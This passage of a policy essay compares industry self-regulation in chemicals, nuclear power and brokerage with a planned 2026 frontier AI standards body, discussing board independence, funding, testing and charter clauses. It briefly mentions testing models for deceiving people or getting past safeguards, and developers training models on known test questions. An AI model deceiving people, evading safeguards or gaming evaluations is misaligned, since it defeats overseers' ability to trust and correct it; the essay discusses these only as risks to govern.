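When the research made news in 2002, the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association made certification by an outside auditor mandatory in 2005. King thinks the research helped improve the programme, and cites a federal report that gave it some of the credit, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

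Certification seems to have had little effect on emissions or accidents, however. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These studies can't rule out a small benefit. The audits confirm that companies have carried out the programme's requirements, as the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* explains, but a company can follow good procedures without reducing its emissions.

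### Nuclear power: inspection by other companies

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Industry executives make up its board. An advisory council of people from outside the industry, such as academics and business leaders, reviews INPO's work and advises the board.

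INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team combines INPO staff with specialists on loan from other nuclear companies. They watch people work, interview them and look for differences between the written procedures and what staff do. They discuss their findings with the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO doesn't make its ratings public, but in a closed session at a yearly conference, it shows chief executives a list of plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin them all. Low ratings also cost companies money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

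Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the first in-depth account of how the nuclear power industry changed after Three Mile Island, and it credits self-regulation with surprising success. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another. Another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public and the government against all of them, so well-run companies had good reason to care about badly run ones.

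INPO also had a strong regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees has called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice revealed a plant assessment to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

INPO used peer pressure for years to get the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to run it better, but this had little effect until the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

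It's hard to know how much of the industry's improvement to credit to INPO. All the operators joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, a difficulty that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for concentrated industries in general. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, though it wasn't always as strict as the gorilla comparison implies. The watchdog group POGO's 1996 report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants, including some that the NRC had treated as resolved since 1978.

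In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant while the damage was building up, but neither organisation caught it in time.

Secrecy probably makes INPO's inspections franker, but it also leaves the public dependent on the NRC. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a consumer group asked for safety reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. A federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them. There is little public evidence of what INPO's advisory council has changed. The council may have given excellent advice, but the executives' ranking, the insurer and the NRC better explain why a company would act on INPO's criticism.

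### Brokers: a private body with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit funded by the firms, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business, whereas an AI company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models.

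FINRA has to file changes to its rules, including those on its own governance, with its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most need the agency's approval. In March 2009, FINRA applied to change the make-up of its regulatory subsidiary's board, and the SEC approved the change that May in its *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change Relating to the FINRA Regulation Board Composition* (2009). The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and review its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's directors therefore can't rewrite their charter on their own, whereas MEF Forum's largely can.

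FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires the board to have more public governors (board members) than industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or a self-regulatory organisation. The board has 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive. Public governors therefore hold half of the 22 seats, and if everyone votes they need at least one other vote to win. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the remaining governors, including all the public ones, from candidates its nominating committee puts forward. The chair, Scott Curtis of Raymond James, holds an industry seat.

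FINRA's advisory committees mostly represent the industry. About 100 industry members and 30 others serve on 12 committees, according to FINRA's *Advisory Committees* page. Four committees routinely comment on proposed rules before the board considers them, and only one of those, the Investor Issues Committee, has a name that refers to customers. Small firms elect half the members of another, which comments on every rule proposal, according to FINRA's *Small Firm Advisory Committee (SFAC)* page. Outsiders have half the votes at FINRA, and companies can use the committees to explain the practical problems with a rule. The Frontier Model Forum's founders wanted the reverse, with company directors deciding and outsiders advising.

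Even with these powers, FINRA has many critics. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of serving the firms that fund it. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but didn't use the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the consequences by cutting staff, so a year without labels doesn't prove that FINRA was lenient, though the gap between 13 and none is wide.

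Critics also dispute who counts as public. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, found in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors had joined after long careers in the securities industry. It raised concerns about five of the 13 then serving. They included Eileen Murray, co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater, and William Heyman, the board's chairman and an investment executive at an insurance company, according to InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*. These careers didn't necessarily break the by-laws, which cover business relationships with brokers but don't bar brokers' former employees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a wider concern about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest pull a board away from the public's priorities.

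The current board still has some of these ties. FINRA lists 11 public governors, including a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley. Two others used to run the SEC division that oversees FINRA. Their knowledge is useful, but only one of the 11, the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund, obviously works for people whose savings are at stake.

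FINRA has mostly responded to critics by publishing more information. It began posting more about its closed board meetings, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018), although David Burton of the Heritage Foundation still wanted the meetings to be public. FINRA has also published descriptions of some committees and explained how it fills vacancies. These changes make it easier to follow FINRA's work or apply for a seat, but they don't change the definition of a public governor.

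### Does a shared reputation make firms police each other?

Companies sometimes share a reputation, and one firm's accident can bring new laws for all of them. This seems a good explanation of why self-regulation begins. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts.

A shared reputation does less to explain whether firms follow the code. It also invites free riding, because a careless firm benefits from the others' good name (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*). A trade association can also protect a reputation through public relations without fixing the underlying problem, whereas people who share a fishing lake can't restore the fish by advertising.

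Nuclear companies did police each other, but their circumstances were unusual. The table compares them with the other industries and with AI.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Broking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 185 in 1991 | Every reactor operator | Several thousand firms | Six in the Frontier Model Forum |
| Did members compete for customers? | Yes | Very little in the 1980s | Yes | Yes |
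| Could a firm easily stay outside? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What could outsiders measure? | Toxic releases | Plant performance, through the NRC | Complaints, finances and trading | Test results, without agreed measures |
| Agency behind the body | None enforcing the code | NRC | SEC | None |

AI only partly meets the condition of a shared reputation. The leading developers are few enough to watch each other closely, and a disaster caused by one model would probably lead to restrictions on the rest. But they compete for the same customers. Power companies in the 1980s mostly served separate areas, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another's plant without taking its customers. Google can't send its staff to watch OpenAI train an unreleased model. Customers also know ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by name, so a scandal at one company may help its rivals.

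Peer pressure is also harder to apply in AI because companies' performance is difficult to measure. Nuclear executives took INPO's ranking seriously partly because they accepted that it measured something real. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, and that a test result can go out of date when a system changes. A chief executive at the bottom of an AI ranking could reasonably dispute the test. Outside researchers would also struggle to measure performance, because AI has no equivalent of the public pollution reports that King and Lenox used.

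### Does self-regulation need the threat of law?

INPO and FINRA have agencies behind them that can close a company down, but no agency enforced Responsible Care's code. This fits the common view that self-regulation works mainly when companies fear the law. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion and suggested that "informed outsiders" may need to impose penalties, because competitors can misuse penalties and antitrust law limits what a trade association can do.

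Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when a promise to self-regulate led to better compliance. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

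Regular inspection therefore seems to help, while promises that companies make to escape a specific penalty are less effective, perhaps because those companies mainly want the threat to go away. A correlation can't establish the reason, and air pollution is easier to inspect than AI safety, but the finding is more useful than a general belief that threats make companies behave better.

AI companies meet one of these two conditions better than the other. The Frontier Model Forum's founders made their promises in 2023, before the US state laws on frontier AI existed, so they weren't responding to an explicit penalty under those laws. But no federal agency inspects AI developers as the NRC inspects reactors, although state laws now punish some broken promises. Short and Toffel's result on poor compliers is also discouraging, because it suggests that voluntary rules do least for the companies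 that need them most.

### Can self-regulation delay law?

There is good evidence that companies hope self-regulation will stave off government regulation. According to Partridge, industry leaders said when Responsible Care began that if they didn't clean up their act, the government would. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, a researcher who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. In slides about the programme for a government meeting, Philips listed a stronger position on reform of the main federal chemicals law among the benefits of a new product safety code.

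It's harder to show that the hope came true. Congress reformed that chemicals law in 2016, but the slides don't show whether it would have acted sooner, or more strictly, without the code. Philips also described voluntary programmes as a possible "blueprint" for legislation, so a code that delays one law could still improve a later one. A programme with a defensive motive can still be useful. Basta grants that Responsible Care may have started as a way to head off regulation, but finds its later move to compulsory audits remarkable.

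Voluntary rules can delay law only if legislators accept them as a substitute, and several states have passed AI laws anyway. The risk of delay is greater at the federal level, because some supporters of a FINRA-style body for AI, including former White House adviser David Sacks, prefer it to direct government regulation, as Kahn reports. FINRA is a poor argument for delaying legislation, because its authority rests on a federal law. Responsible Care took 17 years to make outside certification mandatory, so if legislators try a voluntary AI body first, they could set a date by which outside checks must begin and pass a law if the companies miss it.

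## How would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be governed?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of FINRA for AI, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a similar body without the government, which they tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No charter has been made public. The best evidence of how SAFA would work is Hassabis's essay and press reports citing unnamed sources, and neither shows who would control the board.

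### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Hassabis asked the United States to establish a standards body for the most capable models. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire. The federal government would oversee the body, as the SEC oversees FINRA.

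The standards body would choose benchmarks and decide what results make a model "frontier-class". At first, companies with such models would voluntarily share new ones up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get past its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security.

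Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The requirement could apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download, but not to models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

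The companies would help to write the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. He set no date for this, so the companies could be helping to write the tests for their own models for a long time.

The companies had a practical reason to want such a body. In June the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Restoring access took about two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic said there were no rules for that process. A published test would make such decisions more predictable, but, as TechCentral points out, the government could still issue the same order again.

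Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had praised the proposal, mostly in measured terms. Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions".

### How many independent directors?

Hassabis wrote in his essay that the board "includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives", but he gave no numbers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, describes a "majority-independent board" of Turing Award winners, other experts, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis probably intended an independent majority but didn't say so in the essay. Companies could therefore comply with the essay's description and still appoint only two outside experts.

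A board of eleven with four independent experts would satisfy the essay's wording, but the seven company directors could win every simple majority vote without them. If six of the eleven were independent experts, the company directors would need at least one expert's vote.

The difference matters most for decisions that Hassabis left to the body. It would set the threshold for a frontier model, which would determine which companies face review. If it also decided when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, a board with a company majority could keep finding that the tests needed more work. Similarly, Axon became the only judge of its own face recognition once its old ethics board was gone.

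Whether independent members hold a majority also depends on who counts as independent. An open-source representative might work for a company that releases open models, and a prize-winning scientist might own shares in an AI developer. If an eleven-seat board had six independent experts and one was such a scientist, only five would be independent, which is short of a majority. Critics of FINRA made a similar complaint about public governors who had spent their careers in the securities industry.

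### How the government dropped out

The government route looked promising at first. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would answer to the SEC. Although the SEC's expertise is in finance, it was a natural choice because, according to Kahn, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

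The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A fuller Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition would have given officials who already disliked the order two powerful allies.

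The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved, 李 reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create the body without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Congress offered no quick alternative; MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported in October that senators had left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

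Unlike FINRA, a private authority without federal oversight could rewrite its own charter unless the charter prevented it, and developers could refuse to join. Coordinating a slowdown would also be much riskier, because a private agreement to delay products can break competition law. Of the main parts of Hassabis's plan, voluntary testing and industry funding would be the easiest to keep without the government.

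### What the three companies are planning

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed talks between the three companies in mid-September. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

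A working group was discussing what the authority would do and who would lead it. According to 李, SAFA would support third-party tests of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for outside auditors. Setting those qualifications could give the authority a lot of influence, since the White House accord of September lets each company choose its own auditor.

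The working group had discussed several well-known people for chief executive, chair and other posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had not contacted everyone on the list, and some candidates may no longer have been under consideration. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

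Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano came up as candidates for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Both know the subject extremely well, but both would need careful conflict-of-interest rules. METR might seek approval as an auditor under rules that Barnes had helped to write, and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI's models. They could withdraw from those decisions, but a body with only one scientific adviser would then have nobody to advise it, whereas a committee could continue without one member.

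The reports describe the adviser's post but not the adviser's rights. An adviser who could see test results, publish advice and demand a written reply would have some real influence, but without these rights the post would mostly serve to improve the authority's reputation. The companies' record gives some reason to ask for the rights in writing, since all three founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose promised advisory board never publicly appeared.

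Several other points were still open in September:

- **Testing.** The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself.
- **The government's testing centre.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models. The group had not settled how the two would divide the work.
- **Membership.** SAFA would define which models need evaluation, but the rules for joining were undecided. The group didn't expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, although their models could qualify later.
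- **Enforcement.** The companies hadn't set out what powers SAFA would have, according to Stan.

Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test frontier models properly and wanted to add further evaluations. Their doubt was reasonable. Kahn reports that the centre's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis that spring and summer and couldn't even talk to other agencies, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member.

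If SAFA did its own testing, however, it would write the standard, test models against it and decide which of its competitors were qualified evaluators. It could fill a gap in public testing, but it would have an interest in that gap remaining. The companies might find it easier to pay for a private laboratory than to persuade Congress to fund a public one, and legislators could then see less need for a public laboratory.

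### Its status in December 2026

As of early December, SAFA appears to be only a plan. None of the three companies has publicly announced a launch, and there is no public board, member list or charter. A launch in early 2027 would still fit the reported schedule. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, though he said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

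The same three companies also signed the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly on industry standards. President Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere were among ten companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to developing and following common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

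These efforts could support one another, with SAFA doing the detailed work for all of them. They could also let companies choose which standards to follow. A developer that disliked SAFA's test could instead cite its commitments under the accord or the Paris call, which are both vague enough to allow this.

### Should a federal agency decide?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would prefer a stronger body than the one his company is helping to plan. In June, he argued that requiring companies to disclose information was no longer enough, because the most serious risks had become real. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would base the stronger body on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

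Under Amodei's plan, qualified third parties would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other risks. A government agency could block a dangerous model or withdraw one already on the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic can want this and help with SAFA without contradiction, since a voluntary body could develop the tests while Congress decides about an agency, though it could also make that decision seem less urgent to Congress.

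OpenAI's proposal is weaker on this point. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares the two companies' frameworks and finds that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. Altman has separately called for an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The three companies therefore started with different ideas about who should have the final decision on a dangerous model, which may be one reason the reports about SAFA are vague on enforcement.

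Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, objects in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* to any plan that leaves a federal official in charge. Gadinis writes that after the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A President could dismiss an AI regulator who refused to approve a friendly company's model or to block an unfriendly one's. After the Fable episode, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could use the same kind of order against any laboratory "that becomes inconvenient", TechCentral reports.

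This argument is strong against giving one official wide discretion, but weaker against having an agency at all. According to Gadinis, the President also controls the agency that certifies aircraft, and people still want that agency to certify them. Congress could limit an AI agency to published tests, require written reasons for its decisions and let companies appeal to a court. Under a rival proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency, would write the standards, and government and independent experts would do the testing, according to MeriTalk. The President would still have influence over NIST, but political interference would be harder to hide in a detailed technical standard than in a single decision about a model.

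### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads research at the non-profit LawZero, accepted that a voluntary start might be practical. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards, according to Kahn. Hassabis had written only that compulsory review "could quickly follow". A roadmap would need at least a date, a test of readiness and somebody other than the companies to apply that test.

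Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary standards work. He notes that international bodies on money laundering and banking succeeded because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties. TechCentral quotes him as saying that if companies can choose whether to comply, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Wheeler also warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems and let governments appear to act. 李 reports a similar worry about SAFA from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public concern.

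A voluntary trial period is justified because nobody yet knows which tests work. A law that required developers to pass a poor test could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and it would be slow to correct. These risks don't justify letting the companies being tested decide when the trial ends.

SAFA's membership agreement could partly substitute for law, an option neither side discusses much. Because the agreement is a contract, it could require members to submit every frontier model for review and let SAFA publish the results. Each company would still decide for itself whether to release a model, which is safer under competition law than a joint rule against release. The requirement would bind only members, but covering Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be a good start.

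### Cohere and Meta

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who writes the rules, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to object, but it also signed the Paris call, which shows that it isn't against common standards in general.

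Hassabis's exemption for smaller developers would address only half of the complaint. A company like Cohere could avoid the cost of testing while its models stayed below the threshold. But Hassabis told Axios that frontier status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If banks and hospitals came to see SAFA's review as a sign of quality, a company without it could lose customers to one that had it, even if its models were less dangerous. Once a growing company reached the threshold, it would have to follow rules that its larger rivals had written, and it would have a smaller legal team than they did.

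The evidence so far doesn't support calling SAFA a cartel. Cartels normally fix prices or limit output, and SAFA's reported functions include neither. But a standards body can still exclude competitors, as the boiler case showed. The charge would be easier to dismiss if smaller developers had votes and a quick way to appeal.

Meta's position is less clear than people often suggest. Politico reported that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a FINRA-like body in a phone call, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. But Meta does not seem to have publicly refused to work on joint standards, and Zuckerberg later signed the White House accord, which promises regular meetings on them. Meta therefore appears to object mainly to a new regulator or an authority close to one. It hasn't explained its reasons in detail, but it might well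 dislike a body whose standards three of its competitors had drafted.

If SAFA's members accepted delays for testing while Meta stayed outside and did not, Meta could release new models sooner, and the members would have a reason to relax their own rules. SAFA's founders may decide to start with three willing companies rather than wait for every company to join. They would then need to make it easy for Meta to join later without offering it weaker terms than the other members.

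### A standard-setter that companies don't control

Gadinis thinks the companies already have many of the processes they need to govern themselves. Microsoft, for example, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time face recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that such reviews took place. He therefore wants a written standard that laboratories must meet and a profession of auditors to verify that they have met it.

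He takes accounting as his model. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was what he calls "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the founders separated the board that wrote the standards from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

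The veto is a good way to address Gadinis's worry about presidents because government officials could keep an unsuitable person off the board but couldn't order the board to approve a particular model. The group would also include regulators from several countries, so no single government would control it.

The history also shows how long independence can take. The accountants took 28 years to get from their first committee to the reform, and they changed because they wanted an outside authority to approve their work. SAFA has no such authority to approve its work. Accounting is also more mature than AI testing. Two auditors who examine the same company's cash should get the same figure, but two laboratories can test the same model and reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is. An auditor could still check whether a developer had run the tests it promised, which would be useful but wouldn't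 show that the tests were good.

### Separate money for separate jobs

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, start with the problem of who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which damaged public trust in the ratings. A body that depends on AI companies while judging their models would face the same suspicion. Independent directors help, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's make-up is enough.

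They would split the work into three parts.

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A neutral standard-setter | Only sources outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Research and public-interest organisations, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not fully settled |

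For the first function, "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the standards. Company money may do less harm in the second, because many evaluators with different views can use the same software. It can still do harm, because tools make some risks easier to measure than others, and a company could prefer to fund a good test for cyberattacks over one for emotional dependence on chatbots. MLCommons also has industry representatives on its board, so somebody outside the industry should help choose which tools it builds.

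Each developer would sign a single agreement to commit funds for several years and give evaluators access to its models, including ones it uses only internally. If the two commitments were separate, a company could keep paying while quietly refusing to show evaluators its most worrying model. Today companies generally grant access one release at a time, under secrecy agreements, and can decline the next request.

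Nguyen and colleagues also address security risks that FINRA never faced. Evaluators may discover that a model can help someone build a weapon, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. They recommend publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings to the company concerned and classifying only the dangerous details. A small group within the intelligence services could help evaluators understand current threats, but the government would not write the tests. They want these limits in place before the first secret finding, since officials tend to classify more when there are no set limits.

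The body would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and set aside some money to study effects on rights such as privacy. This would help address the complaint that an all-American board would give no say to people in countries that use frontier models but don't build them, even though they would live with the authority's decisions. SAFA's reported plans do little to address this complaint.

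Neutral funding is the hardest part of this design to achieve. The proposal doesn't identify a source large enough to pay for the standards year after year. Governments could contribute, but their money can bring political pressure, and charitable foundations often have donors who made their fortunes in technology. However, writing standards costs far less than testing models, so the neutral share need not be enormous. SAFA could begin by paying its standards staff from an endowment that no company could withdraw, though this would fall short of the proposal's rule if the money came from AI companies.

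### Clauses for a charter

A charter could answer many of these objections, provided that it puts the answers in binding language. The table suggests clauses for SAFA.

| Objection | Clause |
|---|---|
| Companies could outvote the outside experts | Independent directors hold a majority of all seats, and the charter defines independence to cover jobs, grants, shares and recent employment |
| Companies could choose agreeable experts | A separate committee nominates independent directors, who serve one fixed term; regulators from several countries may veto a nominee |
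| Companies pay for their own standards | Neutral money pays for standards; company money goes to shared tools, on commitments of several years |
| Review could stay voluntary forever | Members must submit every frontier model from a fixed date, unless the independent directors publish reasons for a delay |
| A rule without a penalty is only a suggestion | The authority publishes every missed review and can suspend a member's vote |
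| Large developers could exclude small ones | Smaller and open-source developers elect directors; anyone may comment on thresholds and appeal to people with no stake in the result |
| The President could control the authority | No government may appoint a majority, remove a director or order a test result |
| Testers might see only what companies choose | Members grant access to internal models, with tests the companies haven't seen |
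| Advisers could lend their names and be ignored | Advisers see test results, publish their advice and get a written reply within 60 days |

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, makes a related case for some of these clauses. It argues that overseers should make binding decisions, get public answers to their other recommendations and choose their own members. It also argues that companies should not be able to take back funding after an unwelcome decision. Yoshino and Lemos are recommending features of their own institution, but they have also seen how these features work in dealings with a large company.

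The clauses on deadlines and access would probably meet the most resistance. A company gives up fairly little by accepting independent directors if the board has little to decide, but much more if those directors can see an unreleased model and publish what they find. Negotiators short of time might therefore agree on the board first and leave access for later, as the founders of the Frontier Model Forum did with their charter. Settling both together would be better, because an independent majority without access would have to rely on the companies' own account of their models when voting.

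Any change to these clauses should require a separate majority of the independent directors and a public notice period long enough for outsiders to object. Otherwise the founding companies might weaken the terms once public attention fades.

SAFA's charter cannot bind developers that do not join, such as Meta or a Chinese developer. Governments could give them a reason to join by accepting SAFA's reviews when buying AI systems or checking compliance with their own laws. Governments could also refuse to accept the reviews until SAFA met conditions on independence, as the SEC did with the accountants. Those conditions would give SAFA's founders a reason beyond good intentions to adopt the stricter clauses, and the founders would know which clauses mattered before they finished drafting the charter.
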